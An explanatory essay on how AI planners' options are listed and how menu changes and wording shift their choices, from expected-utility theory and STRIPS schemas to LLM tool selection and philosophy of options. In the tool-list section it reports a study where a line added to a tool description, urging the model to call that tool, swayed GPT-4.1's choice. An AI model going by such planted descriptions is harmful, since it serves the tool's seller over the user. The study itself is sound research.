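# How an AI planner's options are specified, and how their presentation changes its choices

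## Options, menus and descriptions: the basic ideas

An AI planner is a computer system that compares possible courses of action, called its options, and selects one. Some planners receive their options from a programmer, a website or another program, and others generate their own. A planner can select only from its list of options, so whoever draws up the list partly determines the choice. The way the options are presented also affects the choice. Psychologists and economists have known for decades that people choose differently when someone adds an option that hardly anyone wants, or rewords the existing ones, and researchers have since found similar effects in AI systems.

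Suppose a traveller in Amsterdam asks a software agent to get her to Berlin by six on Friday evening for no more than €150. The agent has a web browser, her saved payment card and access to her e-mail. It could buy any available seat on a train, coach or flight. It could also write back to ask whether half past six would do, or buy nothing at all. It could pay €400 for a business-class fare, since the budget is only an instruction and the card would go through. It could cancel the hotel she has booked for another trip and put the refund towards the ticket. All of these options belong to the *feasible set*, which is everything the system could do in its situation, whether or not anyone has listed it.

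The agent queries a travel site, which returns twelve journeys. Those twelve are the *menu*, the options presented to the planner for one decision. If the agent had drawn up its own shortlist, that shortlist would be the menu. A menu is usually a small part of the feasible set, but it can also include options that aren't feasible, such as a fare that sold out a minute ago. The agent may read and compare only the first four results. Those four form the *considered set*, the part of the menu that the planner evaluates.

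The traveller's employer might configure the booking tool to hide every fare above €150. This is a *restriction*, a rule or mechanism that keeps feasible actions off the menu or prevents their execution. It rules out the €400 ticket, but it may also rule out tickets the traveller would accept. If every journey that arrives by six costs €155, the agent will fail at the task, even though the traveller would gladly have paid the extra five euros.

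Economists have mostly worked with two of these sets, the feasible and the considered. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) uses S for the feasible set and Γ(S) for the part of it that the chooser pays attention to. In the paper's example, a person looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there, although she would have preferred an item on a later page. An observer would be wrong to infer from her choice that she likes the item she picked best. Similarly, if the booking agent buys a ticket for €120 when a better one was on sale for €80, the site may not have listed the cheaper ticket, the site may have listed it ninth when the agent stopped at four, or the agent may have compared the two and judged badly. Each fault needs a different repair, and an observer cannot tell from the purchase alone which one occurred.

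Changing the menu and watching what the agent chooses can show a little more about which options it considered and how it ranked them. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the chooser has overlooked leaves the set of considered options unchanged. An agent that reads only the first four results fits this assumption, because it reads the same four if the ninth is removed, and the fifth moves up only if one of those four is removed. If deleting a journey the agent had not chosen changes its purchase, then on this assumption the agent must have considered that journey and ranked it below the one it originally bought.

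Stopping at four is not necessarily a defect. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) would count it against a decision-maker's intelligence only if the decision-maker could recognise and evaluate every option without effort and still disregarded some. An agent needs time and computation to read and compare results.

### The rule for choosing, and what it takes as given

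The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the decision-maker prefers an outcome. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, lightly adapted, the expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes option *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In words: multiply the value of each thing that might happen by its chance of happening, and add up the results. Some invented figures for the Berlin trip show the rule at work.

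| Option | Fare | Chance of arriving by six | Utility if on time | Utility if late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct train | €120 | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Train with a change at Hanover | €70 | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Early direct train | €80 | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |

The rule selects the €120 direct train if the agent evaluates only the top two rows, and the early train if it evaluates all three. The formula would not have made the agent look for the early train. The rule also has no minimum score, so if every journey on the list is bad, it selects the least bad one unless the list also includes "buy nothing and report back".

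Decision theory usually takes the set of options as given. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) write the chooser's problem as max{u(x) : x ∈ A}, which means finding the alternative with the highest utility in A, the set the chooser faces. They list awareness of the possible alternatives among their assumptions about rationality. Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as starting from a "predetermined choice set". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a walker who may take an umbrella or leave it at home. The decision table doesn't include postponing the walk, and no calculation on the table would add that option.

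There is comparatively little research on how options arise. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, observe that most decision-making experiments give subjects a set of options, whereas in everyday life usually nobody asks people to choose between A, B and C. They treat option generation as a distinct part of decision-making. Tsoukiàs and a co-author surveyed fifty years of decision analysis, the applied discipline that helps organisations choose, and likewise found that articles and textbooks tend to begin with a given set of alternatives, with little discussion of how to design it.

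### Changing the menu

The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the natural requirement that the choice between two options on a menu should not depend on which other options are on it. The choice is *menu-dependent* if adding or removing other options changes the ranking or relative probability of the two.

For an agent that makes one definite choice from each menu, the usual statement of IIA is the economist Amartya Sen's condition alpha. If the agent chooses an option from a large menu, it must also choose that option from any smaller menu that contains it, provided the smaller menu is part of the large one. In Osborne and Rubinstein's notation, where c(A) is the choice from menu A, c(B) = c(A) whenever B is a part of A and c(A) is in B. For example, if the agent picks the Hanover train from the full list of twelve, it must also pick that train from any shortened version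 of the list that includes it. It follows that adding a coach to the list can lead the agent to buy a coach ticket, but cannot make it switch from one train to another.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, for a finite set of options, an agent satisfies alpha exactly when a single fixed ranking accounts for all its choices. The first option in the ranking is the one the agent chooses from the full set, the second is the one it chooses when the first is removed, and so on. For any menu, the agent chose the highest-ranked item from a set that contained the whole menu, so by alpha it must also choose that item from the menu. With three options, only six of the 24 possible patterns of choice across the menus fit a ranking, so alpha rules out the other 18.

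Many AI agents do not choose so definitely, and the same request run a hundred times may end in several different purchases. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a probabilistic version for such choosers in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it as the requirement that the chance of choosing *a* from a large menu equal the chance of choosing something from a smaller menu within it, multiplied by the chance of choosing *a* from that smaller menu. If the smaller menu contains only two options, A and B, dividing the equation for A by the equation for B cancels the common factor. This gives the more familiar form of Luce's axiom, which says that the ratio P(A)/P(B) is the same on every menu that contains both, provided neither probability is zero.

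If a planner chooses the direct train in 60 of 100 runs, the Hanover train in 30 and the coach in 10, the odds between the two trains are two to one. Luce's axiom predicts the same odds without the coach, or about 67 direct trains and 33 Hanover trains in 100 runs. A split of 55 to 45 would violate the axiom even though the direct train was still chosen most often, so testing the axiom can reveal shifts that checking only the most frequent choice would miss.

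People violate both versions. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 visitors to a website to choose between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, rated 8.3 with 9 megapixels. A got 48 percent of the choices and B got 52. When the list also included a third camera, rated 8.1 with 7 megapixels and so worse than B on both measures, A fell to 30 percent, B rose to 68, and the third camera got 2. The ratio of A to B dropped from about 0.92 to 0.44. The third camera was a *decoy*, an added option that is unlikely to be chosen but may shift the choice between the others. On the traveller's list, a decoy might be a second Hanover connection that costs €5 more and arrives later. A *clone* is a copy or paraphrase of an option already on the menu, such as the same direct train offered by another ticket seller.

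A violation can be reasonable, since the chooser can learn something about the other options from an extra one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can judge a pattern of choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

### Changing the words

A *framing effect* occurs when describing the same options in different words changes the choice. The classic demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one; 72 percent preferred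 the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first programme, although the numbers of survivors and deaths were the same in both versions.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, separate this from menu-dependence by writing a choice situation as a pair. A is the set of alternatives, and *f* is the frame, meaning information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway. Their frames include more than wording, such as the order of names on a ballot or the item that an online shop has preselected. To test the booking agent for menu-dependence, a tester can change A by adding a coach to the list and see whether the agent switches from one train to the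 other. To test it for framing, the tester can keep the same list and change only *f*, replacing "90 percent of these trains arrive on time" with "10 percent of these trains arrive late".

This distinction is less clear in practice. Suppose the site changes "direct train, €120" to "direct train, €120, no refunds". The ticket is the same as before, but an agent that now prefers the Hanover train has learned something relevant, so its expected utilities should change. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating such information as a frame. Adding an option to the menu can also convey information. If a rail replacement bus appears among the results, the agent may reasonably suspect engineering works on the line and trust the direct train less.

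Logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, describes an experiment in which Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, asked them to pour half the water into the empty glass, and then asked for the "half-empty" glass. Most people handed over the one that had started full. Speakers evidently choose between "half-full" and "half-empty" partly by what the glass held before, and listeners can infer that earlier state from the wording. Similarly, in the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader may take the omission as a hint about which programme the writer recommends. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the framing effect disappeared when later researchers stated the certain options in full.

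This objection does not apply to some of the human evidence. Osborne and Rubinstein offered about 4,000 people two roulette wheels with every prize and probability stated, and the choices split almost evenly. They then offered the same two gambles with one prize on each wheel divided between two colours, which made it clear that one wheel was at least as good on every colour and better on some, and 93 percent chose that wheel. Both versions contained all the figures, so missing information cannot explain the difference.

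Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the relevant equivalence is informational, which is harder to establish than logical equivalence. He quotes a later formulation by Kahneman and Tversky that suggests a check. A chooser that recognises two versions of a problem as equivalent when it sees them side by side should choose alike when it sees them separately. A tester could show the booking agent the "90 percent on time" and "10 percent late" listings together and ask whether they differ in anything that matters to the traveller. If the agent says no but still buys different tickets when it sees the listings separately, a framing effect is the more likely explanation.

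## How planning systems are given their options

The booking agent gets its options from a travel site. Other planners get theirs from a programmer's description of possible actions, the rules of a game, or a list of software tools.

### Action schemas

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute built a planner called STRIPS. Most planning languages in use today, including PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), descend from its way of describing actions. For each type of action, the programmer writes an *action schema* that states the action's preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and its effects, which hold afterwards. The planner also receives a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other.

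In a standard exercise, a monkey is at place A, a box is at place B, and bananas hang from the ceiling at place C. The monkey can reach the bananas only from the top of the box. Four schemas are enough for this problem. In them, x and y stand for any two places.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from x to y | Monkey on the floor at x | Monkey at y |
| Push the box from x to y | Monkey on the floor at x, box at x | Monkey and box at y |
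| Climb the box at x | Monkey on the floor at x, box at x | Monkey on the box |
| Grab the bananas | Monkey on the box, box at C | Monkey has the bananas |

At the start, only the preconditions for walking hold, so the planner has two options, walking to B and walking to C. It works out where each would lead and what the monkey could do next, and finds the solution: walk to B, push the box to C, climb the box, and grab the bananas.

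If the programmer forgets the schema for pushing, the box stays at B, because no other action moves it. The monkey can be on the floor at A, B or C, or on the box at B, and the preconditions for grabbing the bananas don't hold in any of these four situations. The planner will report that the task has no solution, and a faster computer or a better search method would not change that result. The result is correct for the problem as the programmer described it, but the monkey in the room could still push the box.

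Schemas can also be too permissive. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. This works only if the boat has oars, the oars are sound and they fit the rowlocks, among other conditions. The programmer can't list every condition, so the planner may select an action that turns out to be impossible.

### Fixed actions, masks and affordances

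In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer usually fixes one list of actions for the whole task, although many are valid only some of the time. For the video game Dota 2, such a list had 1,837,080 entries, including purchases the player often can't afford. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies the usual remedy, a *mask* that prevents the program from choosing invalid actions.

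A neural network gives each action *i* a score lᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

In state *s*, the mask changes the scores before this step:

mask(l)ᵢ = lᵢ if action *i* is valid in *s*, and M otherwise

where M is a very large negative number, such as minus 100 million. If four actions all score 1.0, each has a probability of 0.25. Masking the third gives 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The ratio between any two valid actions is exp(lᵢ − lⱼ), which does not involve the masked action, so the mask leaves that ratio alone. An agent of this kind therefore satisfies Luce's axiom, provided that its scores do not themselves change with the menu.

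The mask also affects learning. After each game the training algorithm adjusts the scores of the actions, but it makes no adjustment for a masked action. The agent never has the chance to take that action, so it does not learn to avoid it.

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with the common alternative of leaving invalid actions available and deducting reward when the agent tries one. Their agents played a simplified strategy game in which they had to select a unit and send it to harvest resources. Usually only two squares on the map were valid selections, so a random selection was valid one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map and one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map. The table shows the average reward per game at the end of training, over four training runs. A score of 40 roughly corresponds to solving the task.

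| Map | With mask | Best result with penalties | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, the agents without a mask hardly ever did anything right, so they had almost no successes to learn from. One drawback of masking, shown in the last column, is that the agents came to depend on it. When the researchers removed the mask after training, these agents selected invalid units about 150 times per game on the largest map, in games of at most 200 steps. They still did far better than the penalised agents on the three larger maps.

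A mask requires someone to know which actions are valid. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, worked out how an agent might learn this for itself. They took the term *affordance* from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish, for example. In their theory each action *a* has an *intent*, a description of the result it should have. The action achieves its intent in state *s*, to within a tolerance ε, if

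d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

Here Iₐ(s) gives the intended probabilities of the possible next states, P(· | s, a) gives the actual ones, and d measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The affordances are the pairs of states and actions that pass this test. "Move left" fails the test when there is a wall to the agent's left, because the agent stays where it is. An affordance may still be a bad choice, such as using a coffee machine to make coffee at bedtime.

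Planning over affordances alone was much faster in large mazes, but removing too many actions made the plans worse. When the agent has to learn from data how its actions work, Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value it loses compared with perfect planning is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n))

where R is the largest possible reward, γ is the weight on future rewards, n is the amount of data, |AF| is the number of state-action pairs the agent keeps and |Π| is the number of policies, or complete rules for acting, that remain in contention. The first term in the bracket comes from inaccurate intents. The second comes from limited data, and it shrinks when the agent keeps fewer actions. A strict tolerance lowers the first term, but it can also remove actions that the best policy needs. In a maze of 19 × 19 squares, agents with little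 data did best with a menu of intermediate size, and larger menus became better as the data increased.

The researchers also trained a network to predict which moves would achieve an intent. In a box with a wall down the middle, the network correctly ruled out moves into the wall, including moves longer than any in its training data. An ordinary model without this filter predicted that a long enough move would carry the agent through the wall. But the researchers had supplied the intents themselves, as movement in four directions. The filter would have excluded any action that served none of those intents, however useful the action was.

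In reinforcement learning, "option" is also a technical term for a skill that takes several steps, such as leaving a room, with rules for when the agent may begin it and when it ends. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that affordances could determine when the agent may begin an option.

### Search programs that propose their own moves

A chess program can work out its legal moves from the rules, but the number of possible continuations multiplies with every turn, so it has to select which ones to examine. Skipping some of them doesn't affect its choice of move. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth. Suppose the program has calculated that one move guarantees at least a draw, and then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move. It can reject the second move without examining any other replies, because the opponent could still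 choose the winning one.

Programs also take riskier shortcuts. *Chess AI* describes how the chess engine Stockfish 14 discards lines that seem unlikely to be part of the best play, and searches other unpromising lines less deeply. If a position looks much worse than what the player could get elsewhere, the program drops everything that follows from it. It might therefore miss a sacrifice that pays off only several moves later.

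A language model can generate the candidate moves as well as judge them. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model that writes out a list of *k* legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each. A search program then examines the moves further, starting from these probabilities:

P(s, a) = (1 − ε) × π(s, a) + ε / N

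where N is the number of legal moves, and π divides its probability among the *k* highest-valued moves and gives the rest zero. If k is 5, N is 30 and ε is 0.06 (invented figures), each of the other 25 moves starts with a probability of 0.2 percent. The search can therefore still find a good move that the model underrated. When the model also supplies the list of legal moves, though, a move that it forgets to list has no chance at all.

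Schultz and colleagues listed the moves in random order in their training examples, because with a fixed order the model might have relied on its earlier evaluations when judging later moves, and so played better on one side of the board than on the other. They also included examples that asked for more moves than were legal, which taught the model not to invent moves. The resulting system played chess at grandmaster level while examining about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster.

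### Tool lists and what the model reads in them

A language-model agent's options outside the conversation depend mostly on its *tools*, functions such as sending an e-mail or searching for flights that other software carries out at its request. Whoever sets up the agent connects the tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The model receives each tool's name, description and *parameter schema* (a list of the information the tool needs), but not its code. Instructions can restrict the agent further, for instance by requiring it to ask before it buys anything, and a permission system may block some tool calls.

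The agent composes its own candidate plans from what remains. Schultz and colleagues distinguish internal planning, in which the model works through possible steps in its own text, from external planning, in which a separate program prompts the model for steps and searches over sequences of them. Either way, a plan that relies on a missing tool will fail, much as the monkey's plan fails without the schema for pushing.

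*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) points out that benchmarks of tool use typically take the list of tools as given, so they don't address which tools the model should see. Showing the model every tool is often impractical. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a cloud service with more than 921 tools in its security category alone. Descriptions of just 120 networking tools took up over 166,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) for some models, and one model then needed more than 100 seconds to select a tool and fill in its parameters. As the descriptions took up more of the available space, the model selected wrong tools more often, and the share of requests for which it called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent.

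Most systems therefore use a retrieval program to draw up a shortlist. The agent can then go wrong in two places, since

P(right tool chosen) = P(right tool on the list) × P(right tool chosen, given that it is on the list)

A longer list raises the first factor and tends to lower the second. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, using 120 requests and a library of 370 functions. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to select exactly one tool from each list. In the middle row of the table, a small learning program chose the length of each list.

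| Length of list | Right tool on the list | Right tool chosen when listed | Right tool chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The five-tool lists gave the best overall result, even though Claude made more mistakes with them. The difference was larger on the 23 requests where the retrieval program had ranked the right tool between second and fifth. With five tools on the list, Claude chose correctly in 61 percent of these cases. The shorter lists included the right tool only 62 percent of the time, and Claude chose it in 77 percent of those cases, or about 48 percent overall. Shorter lists save tokens, and the case for them grows as the retrieval program gets better at ranking the right tool first.

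A larger library can make the shortlist worse. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamics calculators with slightly different assumptions, which push the right tool off the shortlist or make it harder for the model to pick when it is there.

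Even when every tool on a list can do the job, the tools' order and wording influence the choice. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models lists of equivalent tools that differed in one feature at a time. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the first on the list in 92 to 100 percent of trials. Parameter schemas mattered more than tool names. When one of two e-mail tools called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When it called the field "receiver", they chose it in 35 to 51 percent.

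At least part of the drop seems sensible, because "recipient_id" suggests an account number and the request contained an e-mail address. The drop disappeared when both tools carried the same explanation of the field. When the request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. The preference for the first tool therefore looks more like a way of breaking ties than a failure to consider the second. But when the tool with the copy field also used the label "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials, even though the other tool could not do what the user had asked.

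Other wording can change the model's choice without giving it a good reason to switch. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description, claiming that it was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent, with each tool listed first equally often. Anyone who sells access to a tool can add such a sentence to its description.

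Models also favor some real, unaltered services over others. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services and rotated their order. Depending on the model, 25 to 37 percent of selections would have had to go to a different service for all five to be chosen equally often. Shuffling the list cannot remove this kind of preference. The researchers propose having the model filter out unsuitable services and then picking one of the rest at random. This is fair to the providers, but it suits the user only if the remaining services are equally good.

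### Why there may be no best plan

An agent whose task takes more than a single tool call has to choose among plans. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that this changes what counts as a rational choice. He first argues that actions often cannot be judged one at a time. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. Carrying both at once might be better than any other single trip, even though it could damage the truck's springs. Two trips would be better still, but the agent will see this only if it compares plans rather than single trips.

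Pollock argues that an agent cannot choose among plans by adopting the one with the highest expected utility, because plans, unlike the actions in a textbook decision table, have no fixed scope. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices, where delivery to office 1 is worth 10, delivery to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. "Deliver to office 2 and recharge" scores 13 and beats "deliver to office 1". "Deliver to office 1 and recharge" scores 15 and beats both, but adding another useful enough errand to the plan for office 2 would put that plan ahead again. Because plans can always be extended in this way, an agent that adopted a plan only when no rival scored higher would never adopt one.

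Pollock argues that the agent can't simply refuse to combine unrelated errands, because the plan it ought to adopt, making two truck trips, is itself such a combination, with the gold and the silver as separate goals. Comparing only *universal plans*, which say what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence, would leave no room for additions. But an agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than Pollock's estimate of the number of elementary particles in the universe.

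Pollock's alternative is to judge a change by what it adds to everything the agent already intends to do. He calls the sum of the agent's current plans its *master plan*, M. A change C may add plans, drop them or both, and its marginal expected value is

MEV(C, M) = EV(M Δ C) − EV(M)

where M Δ C is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if this number is positive. In the office example, the robot can compare the two deliveries against the same background, with or without the recharge in both cases, and office 1 wins either way. The rule resembles the economist Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, in which a chooser accepts the first option that is good enough. The difference is that a satisficer stops there, while Pollock's agent replaces a plan whenever it finds a better one.

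Pollock acknowledges that looking for the best plan makes sense for some agents, such as a mail-delivery robot whose narrow range of tasks may leave few enough plans to compare them all. The same goes for the booking agent with its twelve journeys. When a designer fixes a short menu, "the best option" has a definite meaning, but only relative to that menu. Pollock's rule also doesn't specify which changes the agent will think of. He suggests working backwards from goals to the conditions that would achieve them, and admits that a complete theory would have to explain how candidates arise.

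### Existing plans as filters

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that because people and machines have limited time to think, an agent that has settled on a plan can treat it as fixed and use it to decide what else deserves attention. The agent normally discards new options that conflict with the plan before evaluating them. Never reconsidering a plan would be foolish, so computer scientists who adopted the idea added an override for options that look important enough to justify reopening it.

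Suppose the traveller has already agreed to a lunch meeting in Hanover on Friday and has a train ticket there. Flights from Amsterdam to Berlin are now incompatible with her plans, so the agent need not compare them. Her plans also change the value of the remaining options. Taking the train to Berlin now costs her only the second half of the fare, because she has already paid for the journey to Hanover. If the meeting is trivial and a very cheap direct flight appears, the override should make the agent consider flying after all. It must be sensitive enough to catch such cases without making the agent rethink everything.

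An experiment with a board game gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of this sort of filtering. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022) showed 915 people unfinished games whose aim was to get several pieces in a row. Each person had to find the move that would force a win for X within three to five moves, and could try out moves for both sides on a practice board. A standard alpha-beta search had to examine between 49 and 97,098 positions, depending on the board. People tried only 21 to 40 moves on average, even on the hardest boards.

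They managed this partly by concentrating on lines that ran through X's previous move, so each of X's moves narrowed the choice of the next. The people who did this most strictly solved 49 percent of the boards, compared with 21 percent for those who searched most widely. But they were more likely to miss winning moves for O, which often lay outside those lines. A player who misses one may think X has a forced win when X is about to lose.

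These figures do not prove that narrow search caused the better results, because stronger players may also search more narrowly. The researchers therefore used simulations to vary the width of the search directly. Across 1,760 combinations of boards and settings, the narrowest search usually found the winning move at least as often as wider searches, with much less computation. A wider search was more likely to help on simple boards when the program's estimates of each move were unreliable. The same filter also helped neural networks modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. When they were limited to a small amount of search, their win rate on the experimental boards rose from 27 to 55 percent.

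The benefit mostly disappeared when the networks played from an empty board, where they were already winning more than 90 percent of their games. The test also favoured narrow search because the participants knew that X had a winning sequence and only had to find it. An agent that doesn't know a winning sequence exists has more reason to check what its opponent can do.

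## Philosophical arguments about what counts as an option

A planner evaluates each option under a description, such as "push the box from B to C" or "direct train, €120". A single act fits many descriptions, and some of them lead the planner to rank the wrong option highest. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes a walker who finds a shrub on a Sunday afternoon and wonders whether to try one of its berries. The shrub is a blueberry, but for all she knows it could be a tutsan, whose berries are poisonous. If she eats one, Schwarz treats "eating a berry", "eating a blueberry" and "eating a berry on a Sunday" as three descriptions of the same act.

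An example with invented figures shows why the description matters. Suppose the walker is 90 percent confident that the berry is a blueberry. Her utility is 10 for eating a blueberry, −100 for eating a tutsan berry, and 0 for walking on.

| Option | Chance of poisoning if she takes it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 |
| Eat a blueberry | 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
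| Walk on | 0 | 0 |

If her list contains "eat a berry" and "walk on", the expected-utility rule selects walking on. If it contains "eat a blueberry" instead of "eat a berry", the rule selects eating, although the berry, her beliefs and her tastes are the same. The rule uses the probability of each outcome given that she takes the option, and eating a blueberry doesn't cause tutsan poisoning. "Eat a blueberry" would therefore score 10 even if she were almost sure that the shrub was a tutsan.

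The booking agent could make the same mistake. If its list described the Hanover train as "reach Berlin by six via Hanover", the agent would ignore the chance of arriving late and score the option 10 instead of 7.2, ranking it above the early direct train.

Decision theorists have two main ways of describing an act that leave such facts open. In 1954, Leonard Savage represented an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. Eating the berry leads to a pleasant snack in the state where it is a blueberry, and to poisoning in the state where it is a tutsan berry. In 1965, Richard Jeffrey represented acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so that an agent chooses an act by making a proposition true. Schwarz works with Jeffrey's version, partly because it allows logical and probabilistic connections between acts and the rest of the world.

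Writing options as functions or propositions does not determine which ones belong on the list. Economists mostly use something like Savage's functions, because people have no stable preference for an act such as saying "yes". The same person may say it when offered cake but not when offered mud. But people choose between concrete acts, so an economist still has to work out which function each act corresponds to.

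### Conditions on a list of options

Schwarz starts from the acts an agent can perform. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants. Whether a hiker at a junction turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires, and on the decision to which they lead. Schwarz calls a decision available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. An agent can do whatever some available decision would bring about. He then proposes three conditions on options:

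- *Ability*: the agent can make every option on the list true. If the hiker's list included "lift off into the sky", that option might have the highest expected utility, and the rule would select something she cannot do.
- *Cover*: for anything the agent can bring about, the list has an option that would bring it about. A list with "turn left" but nothing for turning right fails this condition.
- *Maximality*: the list leaves out any option that another option on it entails. If it has "raise your left hand" and "raise your right hand", it does not also have "raise a hand".

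Maximality matters because vague options can distort a choice. Suppose someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open. If they close anyway, it will probably be by accident, so "close your eyes" has a high expected utility. But if you decided to close them, you would be punished. The list should therefore include "close your eyes on purpose", and since this entails "close your eyes", Maximality removes the vaguer option.

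The berry case suggests a further requirement, that an option should contain nothing the agent is unsure of. Schwarz considers two versions. Under *Modal Certainty*, a proposition is an option only if the agent is certain that she can make it true. Under *Deliberational Certainty*, it is an option only if she could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. Suppose the walker has two berries in her hand, one from each kind of shrub, and cannot tell them apart. She can be certain that she is able to eat the blueberry, because she can eat either berry and one of them is the blueberry. But no decision could make her certain that she is eating it. Deliberational Certainty therefore rules out "eat the blueberry" as an option, while Modal Certainty does not.

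Both versions conflict with Cover. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions, and Cover requires a separate option for each. "Shoot at the target" is too vague to tell them apart. A description precise enough to do so, in terms of angles or the forces in his joints, would contain facts he doesn't know.

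Even when there are only two options, it is hard to be certain that you can carry them out. You might be nearly sure that you can raise your arm, but your muscles could have stopped working a moment ago. Listing "raise my arm" as an option also creates a scoring problem. Raising your arm entails that you aren't paralysed, so if you would hate to be paralysed, it will score higher than leaving your arm down, even though your dislike of paralysis is no reason to raise your arm.

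### Acts the agent can perform, or decisions it can make

An agent can also be wrong about what it can do. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) gives the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, walk upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording has the highest expected utility, since it would let her continue without a detour. But the water reaches halfway up her thighs, and she seriously doubts that she can get across.

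Hedden argues that Jane would not be irrational to turn back. "Ford the creek" entails reaching the other side, so its expected utility leaves out the possibility that she tries and fails, just as "eat a blueberry" leaves out the poison. He concludes that an action is an option only if the agent believes it can do it. He also requires that the agent really can do it, because if Jane wrongly believed she could cross, a theory based only on her beliefs would require her to do the impossible.

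Hedden's remaining requirement is that two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Suppose a second hiker has a mind exactly like Jane's but is at a creek that she, unlike Jane, cannot cross. If options depended on actual abilities, Jane ought to ford and the second hiker ought to turn back, although neither could tell which situation she was in. Hedden wants a theory of rational choice to guide agents, give grounds for criticising them and predict what they will do, and he thinks that relying on a difference neither hiker can detect would undermine all three.

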